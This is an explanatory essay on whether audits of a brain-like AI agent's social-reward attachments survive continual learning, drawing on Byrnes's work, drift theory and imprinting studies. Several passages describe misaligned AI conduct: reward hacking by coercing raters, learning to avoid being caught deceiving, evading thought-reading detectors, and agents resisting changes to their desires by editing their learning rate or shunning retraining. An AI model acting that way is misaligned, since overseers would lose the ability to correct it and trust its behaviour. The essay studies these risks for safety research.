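# Does an audit of what an AI's social rewards are attached to stay valid while the AI keeps learning?

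## How a fixed social reward attaches to learned concepts, and what an audit checks

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by experience how to get more of a numerical reward. The designer writes the rule that computes the reward, usually from something a program can measure directly, such as the score in a game. A social reward is a reward signal, fixed by design, that responds instead to other people's states or opinions, as compassion or a wish for approval would. Some AI safety researchers hope that a well-chosen social reward could give a future agent a lasting concern for people.

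No sensor measures whether somebody is hurt or offended, so the agent has to learn what a person is and what offence looks like, and the fixed reward has to become attached to those learned concepts. Before release, an auditor could check which concepts the reward had become attached to. But an agent that keeps learning after release may change in ways that make the auditor's finding false. How soon that would happen is an open question, and nobody can yet answer it by direct observation because no one has built an agent with this architecture.

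### Byrnes's model of a brain-like agent

Much of the thinking about such agents comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part whose workings the genome specifies. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts from random settings and builds a world-model, a predictive model of whatever the animal encounters, by finding patterns in sensory input and then patterns among those patterns. The genetically specified part is in the hypothalamus and brainstem and computes rewards, such as a negative reward for pain and a positive one for eating when hungry. Byrnes thinks someone may one day build an AI on similar principles, with programmers writing the reward circuit in place of the genome.

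The world-model has no labels that the reward circuit could use. Byrnes pictures its contents as a huge number of entries of the form "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The reward circuit can work only with a short list of built-in quantities, such as bodily arousal, temperature or goosebumps. In Byrnes's example, a person may work out that a colleague is looking at a saxophone, but the hypothalamus cannot use that fact.

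Between the world-model and the reward circuit sit the assessors, which Byrnes calls "Thought Assessors" or "short-term predictors". An assessor is a small learning module with an input from the world-model, an output line to the reward circuit and a correction signal coming back. In the simplest textbook form, which is not Byrnes's own notation, the module computes

a = w · h

where h is the current activity in the world-model and w is a set of adjustable weights. After each correction the weights change by

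Δw = η (g − a) h

where g is the ground-truth signal, an independent indication of the right answer, and η is the learning rate. Suppose a spider skitters across the floor. A crude detector in the brainstem fires and supplies a high g, and the patterns active in the world-model at that moment gain weight. Later the mere thought of a spider can raise a and set off the alarm, for instance when somebody says that there is one behind you. Byrnes adds that the fixed circuitry can set η to zero in some situations, so that the assessor goes on producing output but stops changing.

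Byrnes considers the two-part division, the innate detectors and the assessors rock-solid, but calls the particular social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, praises the work as a "remarkable synthesis", but it was written by a sympathetic colleague who had argued in 2016 that evolution probably built many specific training signals into the brain. Nobody has tested the whole scheme by experiment. This matters less for auditing an AI, since programmers could build an agent this way even if brains work differently. We can use the account to list the parts that might change, but not to estimate how fast they change.

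### The symbol-grounding problem

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes illustrates the central difficulty with a remark about politics from his acquaintance Rita, which seems to imply that she thinks he is stupid. The remark ought to set off an innate drive to feel liked and admired. But he learned everything he knows about Rita, politics, and what people imply, and that knowledge exists in his brain as some pattern of firing neurons. The genome cannot specify which pattern, because the pattern did not exist until he had lived for some years. Similarly, a programmer can decide that the reward should fall when somebody thinks badly of the agent, but she cannot know in advance which learned pattern will represent that.

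Replying that the agent will learn the connection does not help, because a learning algorithm needs something to learn from. Byrnes points out that someone would still have to say what supplies the ground-truth signal at the moment Rita speaks. He concedes that a sceptic could instead reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. He has not rejected it himself, and the 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* opens with the same puzzle, using the example of a world-model state that represents "someone insulting me".

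His proposed solution begins with crude detectors. The brainstem can pick out a face, a voice or a human gait without any learning, though not very discerningly (a gosling, working on similar principles, will attach itself to a boot). These detectors raise a flag that means roughly "thinking of another person", and an assessor learns to raise the same flag when the person is only in mind. Another assessor learns which concepts in the world-model go with the agent's own pleasure and displeasure. When the flag goes up, a brief lapse of attention disconnects those concepts from the agent's own body. If they are active at all in that fraction of a second, they reflect how the other person seems to feel. Byrnes draws the resulting compassion circuit as a diagram, but a product gives the gist:

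reward ≈ flag × apparent pleasure × friend-or-enemy × stakes

The flag is 0 or 1. Apparent pleasure is negative when the other person seems to suffer. The friend-or-enemy term is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, so the same circuit can yield compassion or spite. The stakes are a momentary jump in arousal that scales the result. The rule is fixed, but its four inputs are not, because each can come from an assessor, so an audit of compassion has at least four attachments to check.

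Training of this kind also forms associations with whatever else is present. In the comments under *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes reproduces an exchange with a critic who doubted that seeing a spider land on an old exercise bike in a dark basement would make anyone afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that it would, very slightly. The assessor would treat exercise bikes, that particular bike, that basement and that lighting each as weak evidence of danger. After one encounter, the effect might be too faint to notice anywhere else. Spiders on five bikes in five places over a few months would make it obvious, and a long run of uneventful bikes would presumably erase it. An attachment is therefore a matter of degree and spreads over many concepts, so an audit that returned only yes or no would leave out most of what the auditor needs to know.

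Experience even affects which social motive the circuit produces. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts reliably to eye contact. Someone who meets her eye is thinking about her, so the reward for other people's pleasure reaches her mostly when they are pleased with her, and she ends up wanting admiration more than she wants others to be well. In someone whose circuit fires mainly at people who are occupied with something else, the same rule would tend to produce compassion. An auditor who read only the reward's source code could not tell these two agents apart.

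### Reward, assessor and desire

The reward, the assessor that triggers it, and the desires the agent learns from it are easy to confuse. In Rita's case, the assessor is the readout that detects the pattern for "she thinks I am stupid" and passes on a signal. The reward is the negative number that the fixed circuit then issues. The desires are what the agent comes to want after enough such moments, which might be to win Rita over, to read more about politics, or never to speak to her again.

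Desires can go wrong even when the reward and the assessor both work as intended. Byrnes gives the example of somebody who stops spending time with Ahmed because Ahmed is always miserable and the misery is catching. That person's compassion still works, since Ahmed's unhappiness hurts them, but the hurt has taught them to keep away. Byrnes treats compassion fatigue, in which people burn out and leave jobs with traumatised clients, as the same kind of case. A check on what the reward is attached to would pass an agent that had learned to look away from suffering in this way, so an auditor who wanted to understand the agent's motives would also have to examine its desires separately.

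### What an audit would involve

An audit checks, at one moment, which learned concepts trigger the social reward and whether they are the intended ones. Nobody has written a standard procedure for agents of this type, but the architecture suggests one. An auditor can easily record the assessor's output, because it runs along a line that the designers built, into a circuit whose code they can read. It is harder to find out what in the unlabelled world-model the assessor is responding to.

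An auditor would begin by presenting real or simulated social situations to the AI and recording the reward. To test a wish for approval, she might include an open insult, a polite remark that implies contempt, a shouted warning that implies none, and an insult aimed at someone else. If the reward drops at the shouted warning but not at the polite contempt, the assessor has probably attached the reward to loud voices.

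Next she needs a probe, a simple classifier that detects when a given concept is active. She trains it on the agent's internal activity in situations whose content she knows. The probe also lets her cover cases where the concept is active only in thought, as when the agent remembers an insult or plans to avoid one. The probe and the assessor are both trained readouts of the same internal activity, and both depend on that activity keeping the form it had when they were trained.

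A correlation between the probe and the reward doesn't show that the reward is attached to contempt, because contempt may have come with a cold tone of voice in every test. The auditor therefore strengthens or suppresses the activity that the probe has identified, changing as little else as she can, and checks whether the reward changes with it. She then does the same for neighbouring concepts, such as the tone of voice or Rita herself. The agent passes if the intended concept strongly affects the reward and the incidental ones hardly affect it.

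### Three ways a passed audit can expire

The probe may stop detecting the concept. As the agent learns, the internal activity that represents "she despises me" changes. If the assessor adjusts to this change but nobody retrains the probe, the probe will pick up noise or some other concept. The reward is still attached to the right concept, but the auditor can no longer use the probe to confirm that. She may raise a false alarm or be reassured by readings that no longer track the concept.

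The assessor may come to respond to a different concept. For example, an agent that wants approval might spend a year serving customers who tick a box when they are satisfied. The assessor could gradually give more weight to the ticked box than to the satisfaction. The reward would then depend mainly on the box, even though the agent would still have a good concept of a satisfied customer and the probe would still detect it.

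The concept itself may come to cover different things while the probe and the assessor both continue to track it. An agent with compassion for people might learn that some voices it took for people are recordings, and later mistake a few real callers for recordings. Such a change can also be an improvement, since an agent that learns to recognise sarcasm has a better concept of an insult. Either way, the old audit is no longer valid, because the reward now covers a different range of situations from the one audited.

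| What has changed | Where the reward goes now | What a repeat of the old tests would show |
|---|---|---|
| The probe no longer reads the concept | Still to the intended cases | The reward responds to the test situations as before, but probe readings no longer match it, and interventions guided by the probe fail or misfire |
| The assessor responds to a different concept | Partly or wholly to other cases | The probe still reads the concept, but changing the concept's activity moves the reward less than it did |
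| The concept covers different things | To a changed range of cases | Possibly nothing: probe, reward and interventions can all agree, and only new situations near the concept's edge reveal the change |

A change in what the concept covers is the hardest failure to catch, because the agent can pass the same audit before and after the change. The other failures can happen together because the probe and the assessor read the same activity, so a single shift in it can make both outdated. Byrnes is unsure how well an assessor would keep up.

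### Which kinds of learning go on after release

The risk that an audit will expire depends on how the agent learns once it is in use. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) sort these ways of learning into levels by where the change takes place. At the lowest level, information gathered during a session changes the system's answers only until the session ends. At the next level, the system writes to an external store that it can consult in later sessions, while its weights (the numerical parameters that training sets) stay the same. At the highest level, experience after release changes the weights. Continual learning in the strict sense, a lasting change from experience gained after release, begins with the external store.

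Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the difference between frozen and learning systems using an internal state z. A system's answer to an input x is a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so the same input always gives the same distribution of answers. In a system that learns, z depends on that copy's history.

By their account, learning within a session and learning through stored memory were already widely used as of May 2026. Their examples of stored memory include chatbots that remember earlier conversations, files of reusable skills for agents, and retrieval from external documents. Updating the weights from experience in deployment was still being actively researched. They don't count one-off fine-tuning by a user or new versions from the developer as continual learning, because somebody has to decide to make those changes, whereas continual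 learning proceeds by itself.

Changes to the weights matter most for an agent built on Byrnes's plan. Its world-model and its assessors both learn by changing weights, so an audit of it could expire in any of the three ways. Stored memory doesn't change the assessor's weights, but a saved note that Rita only teases people she likes could still change what the agent treats as an insult in every later session. The memory features in current chatbots could therefore already shift what a concept covers, but those chatbots have no fixed social reward of Byrnes's kind for the shift to redirect.

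The monitors that developers run on deployed systems have the same weakness as the probe. Developers calibrate them on tests of the version they release, which, Pacchiardi and colleagues observe, assumes that the system won't change. A monitor that scans a model's written reasoning may flag inputs that the system has since learned to handle, or miss new kinds of failure that appear as the reasoning changes. Updating the system separately for each user makes the problem worse, because copies that were identical at release grow apart and an audit of the released version covers only the version they started from. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge that testing every copy after every update is infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and to individual users.

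## Theory: can the attachment survive further learning?

Whether an attachment lasts depends on whether and how the assessor keeps learning as the world-model it reads changes. A designer could stop the assessor's learning after a sensitive period, a stretch of development when attachments form easily, after which they are harder to form or change. She could also let it keep learning from its own confident judgements, or let it learn only when an independent signal supplies the right answer. Byrnes has discussed all three options, mostly as guesses about brains. Machine-learning theorists have proved how fast errors can grow in simple classifiers that learn from their own judgements or from true answers while the world shifts.

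### Freezing the assessor

In his essay on symbol grounding, Byrnes guesses how a gosling might come to follow its mother. He supposes that its brain has an assessor reserved for "MOMMY". Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude image detector in the brainstem fires whenever the gosling sees something mother-like, and each time the assessor learns to give a high score to whatever the gosling is looking at. After that the error signal stays at zero for life, so the assessor keeps its settings. It fires more strongly the better the view matches what it learned, and innate circuits use its output to reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes wrote this as an exercise in thinking about algorithms, and real imprinting may work differently.

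The design helps an auditor because the assessor has stopped learning. A year of customers ticking boxes can't retrain it, and she can check in seconds that its weights are the ones she audited. But the assessor takes its input from activity in a world-model that has kept learning, so the same weights may no longer pick out the same concept.

A commenter under the essay objected that a few hours seemed too short for a gosling to learn its mother's voice and smell, and that a parent's attachment to a baby has to follow the child as it grows. More seriously, the commenter argued, if the learned representations change as the agent learns, the assessors have to change with them or slowly lose accuracy. Byrnes agreed that this was possible, but thought it equally possible that brains don't have the problem, since catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old abilities, is worse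 in artificial networks than in brains. If representations do change a lot, he doubted that anyone could solve the problem directly, because the assessor has no independent ground truth to learn from. He suggested that the imprinting mechanism might switch off once it stops working, and that the adolescent goose might move on to another drive, such as a wish to be with very familiar geese. He called all of this casual speculation.

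An attachment can fail even when nothing is forgotten, so the comparison with forgetting is less reassuring than it seems. A goose could remember its mother perfectly but come to represent her with a different pattern of activity, and a frozen assessor would then no longer recognize her.

A small calculation shows how such a loss would unfold. Suppose a concept corresponds to one direction in the space of the agent's internal activity, an arrow of length 1, and the assessor has stored a copy of that arrow. Its score is then

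a = w · h = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the stored arrow and the current one. Let the concept's arrow turn by 1.5 degrees a week, always the same way, and let the reward circuit need a score of at least 0.7. The score is 0.97 in week 10, 0.87 in week 20 and 0.71 in week 30. In week 31 it falls to 0.69 and the attachment stops working. By week 60 the assessor doesn't respond to the concept at all. The decline starts slowly, which could mislead an auditor. If she tested in week 10 and drew a straight line through her result, she would expect the attachment to last until about week 88.

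The direction of the change matters as much as its speed. If the arrow moved 1.5 degrees each week in a new random direction, most of the movement would cancel out. The expected score after n weeks would be (cos 1.5°)ⁿ, which takes about twenty years to fall to 0.7. Nobody has measured either the speed or the direction for an agent of this kind, so an auditor can use the calculation to decide what to measure, but not to estimate how long an audit will stay valid.

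Limiting the total change would also help. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), an essay on language-model agents, distinguishes bounded updates, which keep an agent close to the version its developers tested, from unbounded ones, which can take it arbitrarily far from that version. If the developers in the example could hold the arrow within 45 degrees of its starting point, the frozen assessor would work indefinitely. However, this would also limit how thoroughly the agent could revise its picture of the world.

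### Letting the assessor correct itself

In the same exchange, Byrnes imagined an assessor that updates to be 100% confident it is looking at the mother whenever it is more than 95% confident. He thought this might keep the assessor pointed at the real mother as representations drift, but that the assessor could also gradually go wrong until it fired at patterns in noise.

Both outcomes appear in the example. Suppose the assessor copies the current arrow once a week, but only if its score exceeds 0.95, meaning the arrow is within about 18 degrees. A steady drift of 1.5 degrees a week then does no harm, because the assessor catches up with each update. But if the agent learns something that turns the arrow by 20 degrees at once, the score drops to 0.94 and the assessor stops updating. If the drift then continues in the same direction, the score falls below 0.7 within 18 weeks. The assessor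 can also lose the concept without a sudden change. If the concept doesn't come up for 13 weeks, its arrow will have moved 19.5 degrees, which is too far for the assessor to update. Self-correction is therefore least reliable for concepts the agent rarely uses, and betrayal by a friend may be one of them.

The assessor can also be misled by a look-alike, a different concept whose arrow lies 15 degrees from the right one. The look-alike scores 0.97, so the assessor accepts it. If it appears in a week when the real concept doesn't, the assessor copies the wrong arrow. The assessor could still return to the real concept, which is only 15 degrees away. But if the look-alike stays fixed while the real concept drifts away from it, after three more weeks the real concept is too far away for the assessor to return to it. The assessor then gives the look-alike a perfect score every week, and nothing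 in its own output reveals the mistake.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, worked out when this kind of self-correction succeeds. They train a classifier on labelled examples, then give it batches of unlabelled ones, each batch slightly different from the last. The classifier labels each batch and retrains on its own labels before moving to the next. One step they found essential was turning each guess into a definite yes or no before retraining, much as Byrnes's rule rounds 95% up to 100%.

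Their central condition concerns the margin, the gap between the classifier's dividing line and the nearest examples. If the two classes are perfectly separable, data are unlimited and each shift is smaller than the margin, the classifier stays error-free however far the data eventually move. If it starts with some errors, it may train on them and make more. Kumar and colleagues measure this with a loss between 0 and 1 that is never lower than the error rate. Leaving aside terms for limited data, each step can multiply the loss by at most

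β = 2 / (1 − shift/margin)

This factor is never below 2, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. They also constructed cases in which the loss does double every two steps, so this is not only a weakness of the proof. In such a case, a starting loss of 0.1% reaches 50% within 20 steps, or 20 weeks for an assessor that retrains weekly.

Results on real data can be better than the worst case. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell girls from boys in American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years but only 75% on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it on its own labels for the late portraits raised this to 77%. Retraining it on its own labels in steps, moving forward through the intervening decades, raised it to 84%, recovering about two-fifths of the lost accuracy.

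Two of the assumptions may well fail for a working agent. The proofs require the proportion of positive cases to stay constant, but an agent that moved from a complaints desk to a nursery would meet insults at a very different rate. They also require each example to change only slightly. When the experimenters mixed in a growing share of images from the final stage, self-correction didn't help, even though the average changed smoothly. Similarly, an agent might adopt a new concept in 5% of its thoughts, then 10%, then 20%. An auditor watching the average would see gradual drift, but the assessor would get an abrupt change in every thought that had switched. A later analysis, *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), also predicts that self-made labels will degrade significantly when successive stages differ greatly.

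### Learning only from ground truth

Byrnes's account of compassion in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* relies on a different rule, under which the fixed circuitry switches off the assessor's learning whenever the person isn't attending to real sensory input. In his example, someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of the room. If the assessor learned immediately, it would associate the singer with danger. Instead, the brainstem first forces attention onto the spider, and the assessor learns from the thoughts that follow. With compassion, the innate detectors for faces and voices switch the learning on, so merely thinking about a friend can trigger the assessor without changing it.

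Suppose the assessor in the rotating-arrow example refits every four weeks, when the agent meets a real person. Under steady drift, it never falls more than 6 degrees behind, and its score stays above 0.99. A 20-degree jump lowers the score only until the next encounter. A look-alike can't capture the assessor unless it also fools the innate detector. If the encounters stop, the assessor is frozen, and the 31 weeks are counted from the last encounter. An auditor of such an agent should therefore ask for the date of its last genuine correction, which may matter more than the date of the last audit.

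The example assumes that one encounter is enough to refit the assessor, which is generous. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, studied how well a learner can follow a moving concept when it receives a true label for each example. Let Δ be the share of cases whose correct answer changes between one label and the next, and let d measure how flexible the classifier is (for a simple linear one, roughly its number of weights). A learner that uses its last m labels makes errors of two kinds. About mΔ come from labels that have gone out of date, and about d/m come from having too few labels. The best compromise is m ≈ √(d/Δ), which gives, apart from constants and logarithms,

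error ≈ √(dΔ)

If activity patterns are spread evenly in all directions, a turn of 1.5 degrees changes the right answer in one case in 120. An assessor with 100 weights would then have an error of about 1% if it received 10,000 labelled moments a week, and about 9% if it received 100.

These errors don't build up from week to week, though they can in self-training. The results also cover occasional large jumps. But some drift is too fast for any learner. For linear classifiers, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once the drift per label exceeds a fixed multiple of ε²/d, which other theorists proved in earlier work that Hanneke and colleagues summarise.

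The theory also assumes that the labelled cases are a fair sample of the cases the classifier will face. Byrnes's compassion circuit violates this assumption by design, because its assessor gets labels only for people who are present and then applies what it has learned to people who are absent. If the agent came to represent a distant stranger's pain differently from the pain of someone in the same room, no label would correct the assessor's response to the stranger.

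Byrnes wants this restriction because an AI in training could break small rules, escape notice, collect its reward, and so learn to break larger ones. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) contrasts this with how he would respond if an all-powerful being called Omega offered him a series of bargains that nobody else would ever know about. On the first day, 100,000 people are spared HIV if a distant alien gets a speck of dust in its eye. By the tenth day, Omega is offering a bubble tea for his wife in exchange for destroying an inhabited planet. Byrnes would accept the first bargain and refuse the last.

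He attributes the difference to a reward that depends on what the agent is thinking as well as what it visibly does. The thought of the suffering aliens hurts him at once, however far away they are. The assessor that produces this hurt isn't learning at the time, because no people are present, so a run of profitable bargains cannot train it to treat distant suffering as harmless. An assessor that learned continuously might lose this compassionate response that way.

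Commenters thought this account was too optimistic about people. One guessed that at least 1–5% of people would go on pressing the button, and attributed more of people's good behaviour to dependence on others and fear of punishment. Another pointed out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even people who saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes replied that he needs only some people to have robust compassion, because that proves such a mechanism is possible. The history of slavery remains a problem for an auditor, because those onlookers saw real people suffering and their compassion still didn't extend to the slaves.

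The gate can also preserve mistakes. In what Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode", an assessor's output triggers the reaction it is supposed to predict. If someone panics at the thought of any spider, the panic itself serves as evidence that garden spiders are alarming, and thousands of harmless encounters may not change this. Byrnes connects this effect with what the blogger Scott Alexander calls trapped priors. An agent's designer would have to make sure that the ground-truth signal came from the detector and not from the assessor's own output. Otherwise the assessor would seem to be learning from the world while it was only reinforcing its own predictions.

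### Updating desires too little or too much

A reliable assessor determines when the reward fires, but the agent's desires keep changing in response to the reward. Byrnes distinguishes learning that changes only beliefs, such as hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, from learning that changes desires, such as trying a new activity and enjoying it. In the AI he has in mind, the second kind of learning steadily "sculpts" the agent's desires so that they better predict future reward.

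If this goes on too long, the desires fit the reward function too well, including its mistakes. In Byrnes's example, an AI rewarded for human feedback kidnaps people's families to force them to give good ratings. Drift would add new mistakes to the assessor for the AI to exploit. As the right concept's direction turns away from the one stored in a frozen assessor, an unrelated concept's direction may turn towards the stored one. The reward would then fire for the unrelated concept, and an agent whose desires were still updating would learn to seek it out.

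The work an agent does after release can push in the same direction. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this work with human careers, in which people paid by the billable hour may become less honest about their time and negotiators often become more manipulative. The comparison is only suggestive, but it points to a practical difference: developers choose the training situations before release, and customers largely supply them afterward.

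Byrnes thinks it is too crude to stop updating the desires early, before they fit the mistakes, because the agent need not learn the intended desire first. He argues that "don't get caught being misleading" is no harder to learn than "don't be misleading", and probably comes sooner, since other people's annoyance follows directly from being caught. If the updates stopped early, the agent might keep the wrong desire permanently. He prefers to block certain updates in certain situations, as the compassion gate does. A more drastic version would be to find a concept such as human flourishing inside the agent, set it by hand as a very strong desire, and prevent any other desire from growing as strong. He proposed this in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it.

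Blocking updates also causes problems. The agent's eventual desires depend on which ones it happened to acquire first, and perhaps even on the random numbers used to start its training. A desire that no longer updates also has to work in situations that nobody foresaw. Byrnes describes the choice as "pick your poison" and offers no solution.

### When the agent's concepts change

Even if an audit correctly found that the reward is firmly attached to the agent's concept of a person's wellbeing, the attachment could fail if the agent changed its ontology, the set of basic concepts into which it divides the world. In Byrnes's account, a concept is a loose bundle of associations, and new knowledge can separate those associations. He gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, which fits some of what we mean by helping a person and conflicts with the rest.

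A human facing such a case would think it over and notice how she felt about it. An AI that had only been given the concept as a desire would have no such feelings to consult. Byrnes suggests that it might settle on a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also abandon the confused old concept, build new ones that start with no emotional weight, and become callously indifferent. An auditor could easily miss this last outcome, because her old test cases might still activate the old concept and trigger the reward even though the agent no longer used that concept in its planning.

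Byrnes believes that people underestimate this danger because of an illusion. When someone asks whether a strange future would count as human flourishing, she consults her own moral reactions, so the concept seems to cover any case she can think of. One commenter replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason sensibly about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes attributed the good behaviour of current models mainly to their imitation of human writing, which he doesn't expect more brain-like systems to share. But he conceded that he might have been thinking about the illusion in the wrong way.

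A fixed social reward should reduce this problem, because an agent with working compassion could imagine the new situation and notice whether the thought was painful, much as a person does. But the answer would have to come through the assessor, and an assessor trained on the old concepts may not respond properly to the new ones. The remedy therefore depends on the part that a change of ontology is most likely to break, unless real encounters with people retrain the assessor on the new concepts.

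Agents might also revise their concepts by reflection. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that personal identity is just psychological continuity and that caring only about one's own future therefore makes little sense. An AI that valued conscious welfare might similarly come to believe that consciousness, as usually understood, doesn't exist. It could then keep valuing the intuitive idea, value something else instead, or stop valuing anything. The essay also describes what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, as utilitarians do with everyday morality. An agent with lasting memory can keep such conclusions across sessions. The essay is about language models without a fixed social reward, so it describes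 how concepts might change but doesn't show how such a reward would respond.

Some researchers hope to attach desires to concepts that any good model of the world would contain. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical condition under which a concept is guaranteed to translate from one ontology to another. In the exact case, either of two sets of observations must be enough to work out the concept's value, and once that value is known, neither set may carry further information about the other. The text of a letter would qualify if the observations were two smudged photocopies of it. We can recover the text from either copy, and once we know it, we can't learn anything about the smudges on one copy from the smudges on the other.

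Contempt is unlikely to be a natural latent, because a curl of the lip or a single sentence seldom shows whether someone feels it. *Natural Latents* notes that such concepts don't always exist, and that the interesting cases are usually approximate. Byrnes finds the programme "not obviously doomed", but he knows of no concept that would stay well defined in every future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other AIs.

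### An agent that protects its present desires

An agent that understands its own training may try to control it. Byrnes assumes by default that advanced AIs will want to prevent further changes to their desires, because they would stop working towards their present goals if their desires changed. For example, a man campaigning for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that left him blissfully content with the world as it is. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes. An AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change its desires, edit its own learning rate, or build a successor whose desires don't update.

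He thinks this is a strong tendency but not a certainty, since people often accept that their desires will change and think of it as growing wiser. One commenter doubted that this exception would apply to AIs far more intelligent than people. The commenter argued that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried and failed to design a stable agent with no incentive to protect its goals.

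Self-protection would help preserve whatever desires an agent had when it was audited, including any bad ones the audit missed. It may also stop the assessor from learning. An agent that had come to enjoy easy approval from ticked boxes would have a reason to avoid talking to customers face to face, since those conversations could retrain its assessor and, in time, its desires. Avoiding them would cut the assessor off from the ground truth it learns from, which would freeze it without any change to the assessor's code.

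An agent also can't guard against changes it doesn't notice. *The alignment stability problem* (2023) argues that an AI that keeps learning is likely to change its understanding of what its goals mean, even if it never decides to change the goals. Self-protection should work well for a single coherent goal, but an agent that balances several goals might end up with only one of them after enough reflection. Protecting the dominant goal also doesn't rule out slow, subtle drift. The essay presents humans as a somewhat encouraging example, because they mostly keep the goal of helping others even when they gain or lose a religion. But human lives are short, and people may keep that goal only because making others happy is still rewarding. If so, their example supports having a reward that keeps operating after release, but gives little evidence that desires would last without one.

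### Does separating beliefs from desires protect the assessor?

Learning could also damage the assessor more directly. Many safety researchers warn against training an AI on the output of a tool that reads its thoughts. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such training produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. An assessor that feeds a social reward seems to be such a tool, so continued training might teach the agent to think in ways the assessor can't read.

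Byrnes accepts the warning for language models but thinks that a brain-like agent could escape it. His 2026 post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* rests on the fact that brains store beliefs and desires separately and update them in different ways. In symbols that are not his own, let θ stand for the weights of the world-model, which produce the activity h. If a designer trains θ directly on a reward r computed from the assessor's output a = w · h, the weights shift in proportion to

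∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂a) w · ∂h/∂θ

This expression contains w, so training acts directly on whatever the assessor detects. In Byrnes's design, only errors in predicting the world update θ. The reward changes a separate set of weights v, which give each plan a desirability score v · h. The assessor's output therefore affects what the agent wants but doesn't directly affect how the agent represents the world.

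Byrnes soon qualified the argument in a note of 13 February 2026. He considers a detector that punishes deceptive thoughts, and an agent that knows two ways to deceive, only one of which the detector catches. The reward can't create the undetected method from nothing. But if the agent hits on it by chance, reward will make it more frequent, and partly successful versions may lead the agent towards it step by step. Byrnes still considers his design much less obviously doomed than the equivalent for language models, but he accepts that it may not be viable at all.

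Desires can also affect beliefs indirectly, by influencing what the agent attends to and where it goes, and therefore what its world-model learns. In the comments under the post, Byrnes conjectures that some autistic adults who find the innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming may have learned, from early childhood, to direct their attention so that the reaction doesn't start. They would still understand that another person is angry, but that understanding would no longer trigger the usual reaction. Whether or not he is right about autism, an agent could do something similar. Its beliefs would stay accurate and a probe might still read them, while fewer and fewer of its thoughts triggered the reward.

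A commenter had suggested that the human readout might be robust because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for many purposes. Byrnes answered that this usefulness keeps the model accurate but doesn't ensure that the readout can still detect it. The same reply applies to drift, which his separation of beliefs from desires doesn't address. Learning only from prediction errors doesn't reward a world-model for hiding information from the assessor or for keeping it readable. Improvements in prediction alone could turn the arrow in the example by 1.5 degrees a week, and a frozen assessor would still fail in week 31.

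It is also uncertain whether anyone could build the separation. One commenter could imagine brains using such a scheme for simple spatial tasks but doubted they use it for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states. Another proposed confining the reward's updates to the parts of a network that hold desires, but admitted that ordinary networks may have no such parts.

Another suggestion in the comments does deal with drift. Developers could keep a fixed set of labelled examples, such as honest and manipulative answers, and recompute the readout from them at every training step, so that it follows the representation as it moves. The commenter proposed this for a probe, but designers could update an assessor in the same way, giving it a regular supply of ground truth that goslings don't have. The commenter worried that the agent might come to encode the distinction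 in a form too complex for a simple readout to find. Old examples also can't cover a change of ontology, because their labels record what people counted as honest or manipulative in the situations they had thought of.

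## Animal and child studies: how long early attachments last

Byrnes invented his gosling's "MOMMY" assessor as an exercise, but biologists have studied imprinting in real birds for more than a century. In filial imprinting, a newly hatched chick, duckling or gosling learns what a particular object looks like, normally its mother, and then follows that object and avoids others. The bird is born with a tendency to follow something but has to learn what to follow, so imprinting is a natural example of an innate social drive becoming attached to something learned. Human infants also become attached to the people who look after them, and psychologists have followed some of those infants into adulthood.

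Most of this research is about bonds with particular individuals. These bonds differ from a general style of relating to others, such as readiness to trust them, and from concern for people at large. A child can love her mother and care little about strangers, so evidence that one of the three lasts isn't evidence that the others do.

### How experimenters measure imprinting

Most experiments use domestic chicks. The experimenter hatches a chick in the dark and, when it is about a day old, shows it a conspicuous object for an hour or two, such as a rotating red box lit from inside. Later the chick chooses between the red box and something unfamiliar, such as a blue cylinder. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, defines the usual preference score:

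score = 100 × (approach to the familiar object) / (approach to both objects)

A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means that the chick approached only the familiar object.

In one series of experiments, chicks that spent 15 minutes with the box or the cylinder preferred it for at least two days, and chicks trained for an hour scored about the same. The two groups differed only when the experimenters showed them the other object the next day, after which the chicks with the longer training kept their original preference better. Two chicks can therefore have the same score even though further experience would change one of them much more easily.

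A chick's preference also changes during training. After 15 minutes with a coloured object, chicks will press a pedal to see a new colour, but after an hour they choose the familiar one again. The ethologist Patrick Bateson explained this as a brief preference for slight novelty, which would lead a chick to look at its mother from several angles and learn how she looks from each. After four 50-minute sessions, chicks can tell one model hen from another with similar plumage. A few hours may therefore be enough for a chick to learn what its mother looks like, though not necessarily her voice and smell.

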